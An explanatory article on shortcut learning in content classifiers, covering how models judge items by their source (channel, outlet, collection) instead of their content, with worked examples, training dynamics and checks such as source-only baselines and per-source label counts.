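# Shortcut learning in content classifiers: judging the source instead of the content

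## What a source shortcut is

A content classifier is a program that sorts items such as videos, posts or news articles by what they contain. For example, it might sort videos by whether they break a platform's rules, articles by whether they are reliable, or posts by whether they are hidden advertisements. Developers usually build classifiers with machine learning. People label a set of examples, and a training procedure derives a rule that reproduces the labels. Sometimes that rule is a source shortcut, which means it predicts the label from the item's source (a channel, an account, an author, an outlet) instead of from its content. Such a rule can score very well because many sources are fairly consistent, but it fails on items that differ from what their source usually publishes.

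### What goes in, what comes out, and how to score it

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a working classifier that accepts text and images. It returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a separate flag and score for each of thirteen categories, such as hate or self-harm. In most classifiers, a flag means that a score has passed a threshold, which the operator can change. According to YouTube's *Monetization systems or ‘the ads algorithm’ explained*, the company's systems check a video's title, thumbnail, description and tags as well as the video itself before it earns advertising money. YouTube trains these systems on the results of earlier human reviews. These systems act alone only when their confidence is high, and they pass most items to a person.

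To test whether a classifier works, developers split their labelled examples, usually at random, into a training set and a test set. The classifier learns a rule from the training set, and developers then check how well the rule does on the test set, which was not used in training.

Five measures recur in this field. "Positive" means an item of the kind the classifier is meant to detect, here a violating one. Google's machine-learning course defines accuracy as the share of all items that the classifier gets right, and the false positive rate as the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violating. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

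All of these measures depend on the threshold. Average precision avoids relying on a single threshold by lowering it step by step and averaging the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained. The documentation for *average_precision_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, gives the formula as AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ. Another threshold-free measure is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. None of these measures uses information about where an item came from.

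### Content, source and label

Every labelled example ties together three things: the content to be judged, the source, and the label, which is the answer that the dataset records. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, puts this in symbols for news. An article d is a pair (s, c), where c is the content that bears on whether the article is true and s is a "provenance signature", the habits of style, formatting and editing that a publisher leaves on everything it puts out. The label is y. The intended classifier gets y from c. In the dataset, however, s may predict y far better than it does in the world at large:

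I(s; y) in the dataset ≫ I(s; y) in use

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Training rewards a rule only for reproducing y, so it does not favour c over s.

A real article shows how the three can differ. In September 2018 the Daily Mail reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, judged the report reliable and very similar to what the BBC and other well-rated outlets published on the same date. But Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets, had given the Daily Mail a "Low" rating for factual reporting, so the article was labeled "unreliable". This is an inherited label, meaning one that comes from the source's rating rather than from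 anyone judging the article. The article is also a non-matching item, meaning one whose true label differs from the usual label of its source.

### Shortcut learning

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), who used it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to group failures that researchers had been describing separately. They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They reach this definition by elimination, starting from all possible rules. Only some rules fit the training set, and only some of those also work on new items drawn at random from the same pool. The rest have fitted only the peculiarities of the training examples. Among the rules that work on the new items, shortcuts are the ones that fail when the data change in some systematic way, while the intended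 rule still works.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a small neural network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network easily sorts new pictures with the same layout, but it drops to random guessing when the shapes appear in other places, because it has learned position instead of shape. A test set drawn at random from the same kind of pictures could not have exposed this, since shape and position give the same answer on every one.

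Geirhos and colleagues cite a medical example of a source shortcut, in which the sources are hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from different hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could also detect which hospital an image came from in more than 99.9% of cases at both places, so the pixels contained the information needed for the shortcut. The pneumonia detector trained on the pooled images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third. Zech and colleagues could not fully establish what else differed between the hospitals, so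 the shortcut may not account for the whole drop.

A later survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), defines a shortcut as a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, meaning one that links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task. This reliance is likely to cause failures, but the definition doesn't require them. If a channel breaks the rules for years, a classifier that flags everything from it will keep scoring well for as long as that lasts, even though it has never judged the channel's videos. A definition that required scores to fall would miss this case. Under the survey's definition, relying on the source instead of the content is a source shortcut whether or not it has reduced accuracy.

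### How the source gets into the model

The most obvious way for a classifier to learn an item's source is from an explicit field, such as a channel name, an account number or a web address. Other fields can reveal the source indirectly. Verma examined a widely used collection of "fake" and "real" news in which all the real articles come from the news agency Reuters and all the fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Each article has a subject field. The real articles have only the values "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six other values, so a classifier given only this field scored an F1 of 1.000. Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, found much the same in 1,882 Russian documents assembled to study detectors of machine-written text. The source identifier alone separated human from machine texts with a median AUC of 1.0, because the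 two kinds had come from different places.

Source cues can also sit inside the item, as logos, watermarks, datelines or sign-offs. In Verma's collection the name of the agency appears in 99.21% of the real articles, typically in the opening dateline, and in 0.04% of the fake ones. The best-known case concerns photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked into an image classifier that was good at recognising horses and found that it depended heavily on a source tag in the corner, which about a fifth of the horse pictures carried. When they cut the tag out, the classifier could no longer recognise those pictures as horses. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse and rider and barely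 reacted to the loss of the tag, so a mark of this kind offers a shortcut without forcing every model to take it. (The same network had a different bad habit. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the image.)

Diffuse style is the hardest source cue to remove, because there is no single thing to delete. Verma removed the dateline, every other mention of the agency and all duplicate articles, and the F1 of a simple word-counting classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Deleting the 1,000 single words with the most weight in its decisions still left an F1 of 0.926. The classifier's evidence for "real" was newswire habits, such as "said" and the names of weekdays, and its evidence for "fake" was web-publishing habits, such as "video" and "featured image". Some of what remained may be subject matter rather than style, since the outlets did not all cover the same things,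 but little of it looks like a test of whether an article is true.

Recent language models can sometimes identify an author from a single plain text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models who had written a given text, without web search or a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. Rewriting the texts to disguise their style made identification harder, but unevenly. On another set of private reviews, it cut the success rate of two other models from about 41% to about 15%, but on short stories the rate for one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%.

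These models mostly recognise writers whose work they have seen before. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it rated as completely unknown to it. This offers little reassurance about content classifiers, because one trained on hundreds of videos from a channel has already seen that channel's work. It also doesn't need to name the channel, only to distinguish flagged sources from the rest.

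The explanations that the models gave to Desai and colleagues mix style with subject matter, which points to the difficulty of cleanly separating source cues from content. If a channel covers only one subject, that subject is both a source cue and part of the content that the classifier is supposed to judge.

A classifier may still be able to infer the source from other details after the source's name is removed. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar problem in an Amazon hiring tool that had learned to favor men. Removing applicants' names from their résumés would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges.

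### A worked example

Suppose we compare two classifiers on a test set of 1,000 videos. Half the videos come from flagged channels, where reviewers have already found some violating videos, and half come from other channels. Nine in ten videos match their channel's record, meaning that they violate the rules if the channel is flagged and don't if it isn't. One classifier flags every video from a flagged channel. The other judges only content and gets one video in ten wrong, whatever the channel.

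| Videos | Number | Errors of the source rule | Errors of the content classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating, from flagged channels | 450 | 0 | 45 |
| Harmless, from other channels | 450 | 0 | 45 |
| Harmless, from flagged channels | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Violating, from other channels | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The two classifiers score the same on the usual measures. Both have an accuracy of 90%. Both flag 500 videos, 450 of them correctly, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. Both wrongly flag 50 of the 500 harmless videos, a false positive rate of 10%. If they output only yes or no, their average precision is also the same, 0.86.

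The difference appears only when the errors are broken down by source. The source rule is wrong on all 100 non-matching videos and on nothing else. Its false positive rate is 100% in the flagged channels and zero in the others. The source gap is the rate at which harmless items from flagged sources get flagged minus the rate for comparable harmless items from other sources. It is therefore 100 percentage points for the source rule, compared with zero for the content classifier.

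The source rule's score is also fragile, because it depends on the channels' habits. In these 1,000 videos, knowing the channel removes about 53% of the uncertainty about the label. If those habits change until violating and harmless videos are equally common in each group, knowing the channel removes none of it, and the source rule's accuracy falls to 50% while the content classifier's stays at 90%.

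The two kinds of error harm different people. The classifier suppresses the 50 harmless videos from flagged channels, and their makers can't prevent this by changing their videos, because the rule ignores content. It also passes the 50 violating videos from trusted channels, which harms the people the policy was meant to protect. Appeals help only with the first kind of error. YouTube lets creators ask for a human review of a video's advertising status, but a creator whose violating video has passed has no reason to ask. Even a wrongly flagged author may struggle, because, as Kirichenko points out about accusations of machine writing, proving one's own authorship is harder than disputing it.

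### Rating a source is a different task

Rating sources can still be a legitimate task. Zhou and colleagues list predicting the reliability of whole news sites as a separate research problem from classifying single articles. YouTube describes separate consequences for videos and channels, and it may flag a channel whose owner keeps turning on advertising for videos that break its guidelines. The channel's record is the right evidence for that decision. *Navigating Shortcuts* uses birds to show that whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. The background of a photograph is a spurious cue for sorting land and water birds by their features, but if the task is to sort them by habitat, the background is what matters and the birds' features are the spurious cue.

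A source rating may be appropriate in decisions about single items, provided that whoever uses it knows that it rates the source. It is a mistake to report it as a judgement of content. Media Bias/Fact Check can use evidence about the Daily Mail to defend the claim that the newspaper has a poor record for factual reporting. The separate claim that the article about Roy Moore is unreliable was false.

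## How a classifier comes to rely on the source

A classifier learns a source shortcut when the source predicts the label in the training data and the training procedure does little to make the model learn anything else once it has a good predictor. Much of the problem exists in the data before training starts.

Source and label become correlated in three common ways. The people who built the dataset may have based each item's label on a rating of its source. A few sources may have produced much of the positive class. The builders may also have collected positive and negative items from different places.

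### Labels inherited from a rating

Judging articles one at a time is slow, needs people who know the subject and leaves room for disagreement. Organisations such as AllSides, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check have already rated many outlets, so developers often give every article its outlet's rating. This method, called distant supervision, turns a few hundred ratings into hundreds of thousands of labelled articles with little extra work.

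One estimate of how often an inherited label is wrong comes from *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020). Its dataset contains 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, and each article has a label of left, center or right from AllSides. The article's label differed from its outlet's in 1,080 cases, or 3.11%. A lookup table of the 73 outlets would therefore match 96.89% of the article labels without using the text. Always answering "right", the most common label, would match 37.4%.

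Baly and colleagues concluded that a classifier trained on these articles would probably learn each outlet's writing style and associate it with a political leaning. They removed author and outlet names from the text and developed training methods to discourage this.

The 3.11% figure probably understates the error rate of inherited labels. AllSides chooses articles to show its readers how each side covers a story, so it may favour pieces that are typical of their outlets. It is also unclear how independently AllSides judged the articles. Baly and colleagues describe a careful process with blind surveys and editorial reviews, but *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) describes AllSides as a service that gives fixed ratings to whole publishers and so misses variation within them. If many of the article labels began as outlet ratings, the 3.11% mostly measures how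 often AllSides gave an article a different rating from its outlet's.

### What people find when they read the articles

Studies that asked people to label articles directly have found far more disagreement between the leanings of articles and their outlets. *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets* (Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption that articles share their outlet's leaning, and warned that it can fail even in a small dataset. Labellers classified 460 articles about gun policy and immigration as liberal, neutral or conservative. According to a later summary in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson and colleagues, 2023), more than half of the articles had a different leaning from their outlet's.

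*BiasLab* (Solaiman, 2025) reports a similar result for 300 articles from outlets on the left or right. Two crowdworkers judged each article. Their combined label matched the outlet's for 144 articles, was centrist for 72 and was on the opposite side for 54. The two workers contradicted each other on the other 30. With only two workers per article, some of these mismatches must be the workers' errors rather than articles that depart from their outlet's leaning.

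Park and colleagues instead used trained coders, including a former professional fact-checker, and hid the source while the coders judged each article's political leaning. The outlet's leaning matched the article's in 95% of cases, which seems to support Baly and colleagues. However, the coders had first set aside 104 articles they considered neutral, and counting those as mismatches could lower the figure to the low 80s. Much of the gap between 3% and 50% seems to depend on how a study treats neutral articles. Partisan outlets publish many neutral articles but few that favour the other side.

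To judge credibility, the coders checked each article's claims against fact-checking sites, official documents and other coverage. The table shows how their verdicts compare with the outlets' ratings for 662 articles. It leaves out articles from two outlets rated centrist.

| Outlet's rating | Articles judged true | Articles judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 222 | 72 |
| Unreliable | 250 | 118 |

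The outlet's rating and the coders' verdict agreed on 340 articles, or 51%. About 32% of the articles from unreliable outlets were false, compared with 24% of those from reliable ones, so the rating was only a weak guide to whether a single article was false. For example, Bipartisan Report was rated "unreliable", but the coders found 12 of its 76 articles false. The coders also counted an article as false if it mixed true and false claims, and such articles make up most of the 190 false ones in the full sample. A stricter definition would have left even more true articles with an "unreliable" label.

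These articles all date from ten days in February 2018 and concern American politics, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other news. The contrast between leaning and credibility probably does carry over, because an outlet's politics shape most of what it writes about politics, while even a careless outlet gets many ordinary stories right. Anyone who plans to use inherited labels therefore needs to check them separately for each property, by having people judge a sample of items without seeing the source.

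Park and colleagues also trained a classifier on their article-level labels, and it reached 74.5% accuracy. An earlier study with the same features and type of model had reached 87.9% on outlet-level labels. The earlier study used a much larger collection, which may explain part of the difference. But one would also expect higher accuracy on outlet-level labels if outlets are easier to recognise than falsehoods.

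### A contest between few good labels and many inherited ones

A 2019 competition let teams choose between the two kinds of label. *SemEval-2019 Task 4* (Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues, 2019) describes the task, which was to detect hyperpartisan news, meaning articles so one-sided that they ignore or fiercely attack opposing views. The organisers supplied 1,273 articles that three people had each judged and 754,000 that had inherited their publisher's label. They released 645 of the hand-judged articles for training and ranked 42 teams on the other 628, which came from different publishers.

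The winning team got 82.2% of the test articles right. It trained its model on the 645 hand-judged articles after finding no way to benefit from the large set in preliminary tests. The third-place team, with 80.9%, took some of its features from the large set, so Baly and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that all the top systems did best when they ignored the inherited labels. Three other teams used the large set only after cleaning it. They trained a model on the hand-judged articles, ran it on the large set and threw out every article where its answer differed from the inherited label.

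The large set also contained only 383 separate judgements, because its 754,000 articles came from 383 publishers and each publisher had received one rating. Each judgement was repeated about 2,000 times on average. The hand-judged training set had fewer than a thousandth as many articles but more separate judgements. The test articles came from different publishers than the hand-judged training articles, so a model that had learned to recognise particular publishers would probably have gained little on the test.

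Labels inherited from the publisher can still be useful. *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) compared training directly on publisher-level labels with a semi-supervised method, which also learns from items without labels. The methods had different and sometimes opposite strengths, depending on whether the test articles came from the same dataset as the training articles. A developer who tests only within one dataset could easily pick the method that does worse on articles from other datasets.

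### Channels that inherit a label from one video

A YouTube channel's label may itself be based on very few videos. In *YouTubers Not madeForKids*, Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues (2022) set out to predict which channels would publish disturbing videos aimed at children. They used an older study in which people had judged 1,513 children's videos suitable and 929 disturbing. They labeled a channel "disturbing" if at least one of its videos in this sample was disturbing, and "suitable" otherwise. This gave 789 disturbing and 909 suitable channels, with an average of about 1.4 videos per channel.

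Under a one-video rule, the label also depends on how many videos someone checks. Suppose one in a hundred of a channel's videos is disturbing. If someone checks ten random videos, the channel will be labeled "disturbing" about 10% of the time; if they check a hundred, about 63% of the time. Large channels that attract a lot of scrutiny will tend to be flagged even if they are no worse than others.

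Gkolemi and colleagues used these labels to rate channels, which is a legitimate task. Their classifier uses channel features such as keywords and descriptions, without analysing any video, and reached an AUC of 0.873. They propose using it to point moderators to suspicious accounts. It would be a mistake to apply the channel's label to all its videos and train a video classifier on the result, because every harmless video from a channel with one bad video would then be labelled disturbing.

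Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) labelled videos by channel in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They were studying whether buttons such as "Not interested" remove unwanted topics from a user's recommendations, so they had to decide whether each recommended video was on the topic. They name labelling by channel as a limitation and give an example of each kind of error. A channel from the alt-right, a white nationalist movement, sometimes posts music videos, and a science vlogger occasionally talks about becoming an atheist.

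Two of the researchers labelled the channels independently and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.66 and 0.95 depending on the topic. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) This is good evidence that people can classify channels consistently, but it doesn't show how many videos differ from their channel, so it can easily give false confidence in labels that videos inherit from their channels. The resulting errors may matter little in a study that counts how many recommendations disappear, but in a training set they would all push the classifier toward relying on the channel.

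### A few prolific sources

Source and label can also become correlated even when people have judged every item individually and correctly. Positive items are usually rare, so dataset builders look for them where they expect to find them, for instance in the accounts of known offenders. A few sources may then supply much of the positive class. In an extreme case from hate-speech research, a handful of users wrote most of the hateful tweets in a dataset.

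The articles that Park and colleagues labelled show a milder case. Two of the 18 outlets, News Busters and Palmer Report, supplied 79 of the 190 false articles but only 142 of the 706 articles overall. A rule that flagged everything from these two outlets and nothing else would find 42% of the false articles, and 56% of the articles it flagged would be false, compared with 27% of the whole dataset. A classifier could therefore improve its score noticeably by learning to recognise these two websites.

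Here the items that don't fit the rule are labeled correctly, which makes the problem easier to fix. The same two outlets also published 63 articles that the coders judged true. A classifier that follows the rule gets these articles wrong and is penalized for it in training, and testing each outlet separately would reveal the errors. Such items help less when there are few of them. If a dataset contains 500 violating videos and three harmless ones from the same channel, getting the three wrong adds very little to the classifier's training error.

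### Classes collected from different places

The link between source and label is strongest when the positive and negative items come from entirely separate collections. One example is the fake-news corpus whose real articles all come from Reuters. A newer example is the training data for detectors of AI-generated video. Developers make the generated clips with various video generators and usually take the real clips from one or two existing collections.

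*Dataset Biases and Shortcut Learning in Motion-Based AI-Generated Video Detection* (Michels, Jorissen and Michiels, July 2026) tested four leading detectors that analyse motion. In the datasets normally used to evaluate these detectors, generated videos tend to move less from frame to frame than real ones. On a dataset without this difference, the performance of all four fell close to random guessing. How the detectors prepared and sampled the videos accounted for another substantial part of their reported performance. A detector that analyses frequency patterns in the image worked well on every dataset, so the poor results don't mean the task is impossible.

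*Where the Real Clips Came From* (Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traced some of these differences to the video files themselves. To save space, a video file stores some frames whole and the rest as changes from neighbouring frames. A program can count the frames of each type without decoding any of them. In GenVidBench, a benchmark with 6.78 million clips, these counts alone separated real from generated clips with an AUC of 0.999. In three other benchmarks the AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00. The real clips were generally longer than the generated ones (typically 250 frames against 16 in GenVidBench), and the two kinds had different frame rates.

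A detector that analyzes the images can pick up the same differences indirectly. ReStraV, for example, samples frames from a two-second window, and it repeats some frames if a clip is shorter than that or has fewer than 12 frames per second. In GenVidBench the generated clips typically have 10 frames per second and the real ones 30, so repeated frames were a sign of a generated clip. When Cakiroglu and colleagues re-encoded every clip at 8 frames per second, the sampler repeated frames in the real clips too, and ReStraV's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.60. The same features separated two collections of real clips with an AUC of 0.59, so little of ReStraV's remaining performance could be clearly attributed to AI generation.

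*Real Data Lies* reports a consistent difference in quality between the real and generated videos used for training. For still images, *Fake or JPEG?* found that detectors learned from JPEG compression and image size.

These detectors are partly supposed to identify origin, since a generated clip is one that came from a generator. The shortcut is relying on other features that clips in a collection happen to share, such as length, frame rate and compression. This causes false alarms when real footage comes from somewhere new. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained several classifiers on a benchmark and set each to wrongly flag 5% of the benchmark's real clips. Four of the classifiers then flagged at least 15% of the clips in some other real collection, and in the worst case every clip was flagged. Resetting the threshold on real clips from the new collection brought false alarms back to about 5%,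 but the classifiers then caught fewer generated clips.

In a dataset of this kind, the source of every item matches its label. No generated clip comes from the real collection, for example, so nothing in the training set can correct the shortcut.

### Why training favours the source cue

The data make a source shortcut score well, but they are only part of the reason a classifier would rely on the source when the content also predicts the label. Another part is how training works.

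Most yes-or-no classifiers train by reducing the logistic loss. Let y be +1 for a violating item and −1 for a harmless one, and let f be the score that the model gives the item, positive if it predicts a violation. The margin m = y × f is then positive when the model is right, and larger the more confident it is. The loss for the item is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to reduce this loss, and the strength of an item's pull on the weights is

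1/(1 + eᵐ)

At the start the scores are near zero, so every item has a pull of about 0.5. If the model then learns a source cue that raises an item's margin to 4, that item's pull drops to 0.018, about a twenty-eighth of what it was. The model could still learn something from the item's content, but the item now has almost no effect on the weights. Theorists call this gradient starvation, because the gradient (the combined pull of all the items) drives learning.

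This explains why a cue the model learns early can crowd out one it would learn later. One reason the source cue comes first is that sources leave many cues at once. Imagine a simple model with ten features, each either +1 or −1. Nine reflect a publisher's habits, such as how it writes dates or closes an article, and one reflects the content. In the training data, all ten match the label perfectly. The ten weights then have equal gradients and grow at the same rate, so the nine habits always supply nine tenths of the margin. When the margin reaches 4, the habits account for 3.6 and the content for 0.4.

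On a non-matching item, the source's habits indicate the wrong class. The margin becomes 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, so the model is confidently wrong even though its content feature is perfect. More training makes this worse because all the weights grow while their ratio stays at nine to one. This happens when the classes are collected from different places.

Correctly labelled non-matching items change the outcome, but slowly. Suppose they make up 3.11% of the training set, the share that Baly and colleagues found. At first they have little influence. As the model comes to rely on the nine habits, it gets these items more and more wrong, and each one's pull rises toward 1. A model that could use only the source would settle at a margin of about 3.4 on the matching items. At that point each matching item has a pull of 0.03 and each non-matching item a pull of 0.97, so 3.11% of the items supply half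 the total pull.

That pull strengthens the content feature, which eventually outweighs the nine habits. If training time is defined as the step size multiplied by the number of steps, the habits contribute a margin of more than 2 after two units of time, but the model only classifies the non-matching items correctly after about 40. For nearly all of that time, it gets every matching item right and every non-matching item wrong, so accuracy stays at 96.89%. A developer who stops training when accuracy levels off would end up with a model that still relies on the shortcut.

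Inherited labels reverse this correction. A non-matching item carries its source's label, so the model is penalised for reading the content correctly. For the 662 articles in the table above, a feature that perfectly showed whether an article is true would agree with the inherited label on 340 and disagree on 322. At the start of training, its average pull would be 0.5 × (340 − 322)/662, or about 0.014, compared with 0.5 for a feature that identifies the outlet's rating. Neither longer training nor more articles labelled the same way would help, because the outlet determines every label.

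### Where the explanation is uncertain

These calculations concern a linear model, which adds up weighted features. A well-known mathematical result about such models seems to contradict starvation. If some rule can classify every training item correctly, training with the logistic loss gradually approaches the rule that leaves the widest margin around the hardest items. In the example with correctly labelled non-matching items, that rule uses only the content. Both starvation and the margin result hold in the example, but at different stages of training. The margin result describes the very long run, and practical training usually ends well before that. It also assumes that the content feature makes no mistakes, which is true of few real content features.

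The effect is harder to predict in a neural network, which has to build its features during training. Starvation could be more serious there, because a weak pull might leave the network without any useful content feature to strengthen later. But many current classifiers start from a model already trained on huge amounts of text or images. Such a model may have good content features from the beginning, but it may also be very good at recognising style. We can't tell from the loss alone which of these matters more. Switching to squared error, another common loss, doesn't avoid starvation either, because an item's pull disappears completely once its margin reaches 1.

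The evidence on whether more powerful models rely more on the source is mixed. Baly and colleagues cite a study of propaganda detection in which Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues found that errors can rise sharply on articles from unfamiliar sources, and rose more for models able to represent more complex patterns. That fits the idea that a powerful model is better at picking up a publisher's style. But with the horse photographs that had a source tag in the corner, the neural network mostly ignored the tag, while the older type of classifier depended on it.

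## Checking how well the source alone predicts the label

We can't tell from theory alone whether a classifier will rely on the source, but some simple checks can show whether doing so would raise its score on its data. They are quick enough that there is little reason to skip them before trusting a score. To audit ISOT, the corpus of Reuters articles and "fake" articles described earlier, Verma fitted 20 versions of a word-counting classifier in about twelve minutes on one ordinary processor.

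### Count the labels for each source

The first check is a table showing how many positive and negative items come from each source. Waseem and Hovy's well-known 2016 set of about 16,000 tweets shows why this is useful. According to *Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* (2019), 5 of the 1,875 authors wrote all 1,939 tweets labelled racist. The tweets labelled sexist came from 527 authors, but *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that one user had written 1,320 of them and another 964, so the size of the largest sources matters as well as the number of sources.

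The negative items from those same sources matter just as much, because they are what can correct the shortcut in training.

A dataset that merges several collections needs a column recording which collection each item came from. Wu and Hooi (2022), in *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, found that merging had created a correlation between source and label in benchmarks built from tweets.

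### Fit a source-only baseline

A source-only baseline predicts the label using only the source, or metadata standing in for it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general procedure, in which researchers choose which part of the input to keep, delete the rest from both the training and test items, train a new model from scratch on what remains, and test it.

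If the source is a single field, the model can simply be a table of each source's share of positive training items. Sources with few items need some caution, so it helps to pull their shares toward the overall share:

score = (positive items + k × overall share) / (items + k)

With k = 5 and an overall share of 10%, a channel whose only video is violating gets a score of 0.25, and a channel with 40 violating videos out of 50 gets 0.74. A channel that appears only in the test set gets 0.10. These scores can be compared directly with the classifier's on AUC or average precision.

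The baseline should be tested on items that weren't used to build it. If a source has only one training item, the baseline always predicts that item's label correctly, so testing it on its training items can make it look excellent even if the labels are random.

The source-only model also needs to be tested on the same test set as the classifier. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public set of brain scans in which the scans with and without tumours came from different collections. A model that used only the file headers scored 0.959 at telling the two groups apart. On a set of chest X-rays, a header-only model scored 0.992 when the test images came from the training pool, but 0.496, about chance, on the official test set. A classifier that had learned the header shortcut would do badly on the official test set, so a good score there is more believable.

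To interpret the result, compare it with the classifier's accuracy and with c, the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, gives a ratio for this:

(source-only accuracy − c) / (classifier accuracy − c)

A value near 1 means that the source alone is enough to roughly match the classifier's score. Without subtracting c, the ratio can overstate how well the source predicts the label. In one artificial benchmark that Shao built, metadata reached 64% of the full system's accuracy, but the ratio after subtracting c was only 0.03. The ratio is unstable if the classifier barely beats c.

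### An example where the sources are AI systems

In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a baseline of this kind on EmoPrefer, a benchmark about emotions in video. Each item has a clip and two descriptions of the emotions in it, written by two of seven AI systems. A person chose the more accurate description, and a judge model has to predict that choice from the clip and the descriptions, without being told which systems wrote them.

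A simple classifier that used only those names scored 65.5 out of 100 on 1,625 pairs, where the score is a weighted average of the F1 for each answer. A language model trained to judge the text of the descriptions scored 66.5, and one that also received video and sound scored 66.8. The confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the names between pairs and retrained the names-only classifier, its score fell to 47.3. With the real names, the classifier scored 18.2 points above this baseline, which is about 95% of the text model's 19.2-point lead over it.

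A word-counting classifier could tell which system had written a description 99.5% of the time, so hiding the names from the judges achieved little. People also preferred some systems much more than others, with win rates from 32% to 79%. Always choosing the system with the better record in the training data matched the human choice on 66% of pairs.

These labels may still be good. If one system describes emotions better, its name is a fair predictor of which description people will prefer. But a judge could score high on this benchmark without checking either description against the video.

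On the 552 pairs where people chose the system with the worse record, the text judge chose the system with the better record 79.7% of the time, and the judges with video mostly did so 69% to 73% of the time. Two judges that had never been trained on these labels still did so on about two thirds of the pairs. They may favor the same styles that people do.

### Test single words and metadata fields

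The same baseline can run on each metadata field separately. ISOT's subject field predicts the label perfectly, so it must be removed before any other result means much.

Single strings deserve the same treatment. Consider a rule that calls an article real if it contains the Reuters tag and fake otherwise. Given how often the tag appears in ISOT's 21,417 real articles and 23,481 fake ones, the rule would be right almost every time:

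- real articles with the tag: 0.9921 × 21,417 ≈ 21,248
- fake articles without it: 0.9996 × 23,481 ≈ 23,472
- share correct: (21,248 + 23,472) / 44,898 ≈ 99.6%

Finding such strings is harder if nobody knows what to search for. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, offer a test that can run on every word in a dataset:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry a given label, and p₀ is the share we would expect if the word were unrelated to the label. Suppose p₀ is 0.5. A word that occurs four times, always in positive items, has a z of 2. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 55% of them in positive items, has a z of 10. The second word is much stronger evidence of a real link, although a list sorted by percentage would put it far below the first. With 28,000 words to test, a cautious threshold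 for z is about 5.

Gardner and colleagues treat every such link as an artefact because they hold that understanding language means combining words. That is too strict for most content classifiers, since a slur is legitimate, though not conclusive, evidence of hate speech. Checking how many sources use the word is more useful. A word found in violating videos from 200 channels probably reflects their content, while one found in 200 videos from a single channel is probably a source cue. The formula can't distinguish these cases, because it counts a sign-off repeated in 200 videos as 200 independent observations.

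In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) independently checked ISOT. A classifier that used only the corpus's 40 most frequent words, excluding function words, reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 for each class) of 91.8%, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The publication date alone gave 87.7%. In Twitter16, a rumour dataset, the first three digits of a tweet's ID gave 95.9%, because they encode the posting time. Of the 34 datasets given the word test, 12 failed. Frequent words and dates can also reflect topics and events, so a failure needs further investigation before it can be attributed to the source.

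### Remove duplicates

Sources often repost their own material or copy each other's. These duplicates need to be removed before the corpus is split into training and test sets, because a classifier can get a repeated item right by remembering it. Verma found 6,251 duplicates in ISOT, all but 225 of them among the fake articles. When he split the corpus at random without removing them, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.37%) also appeared word for word in the training set.

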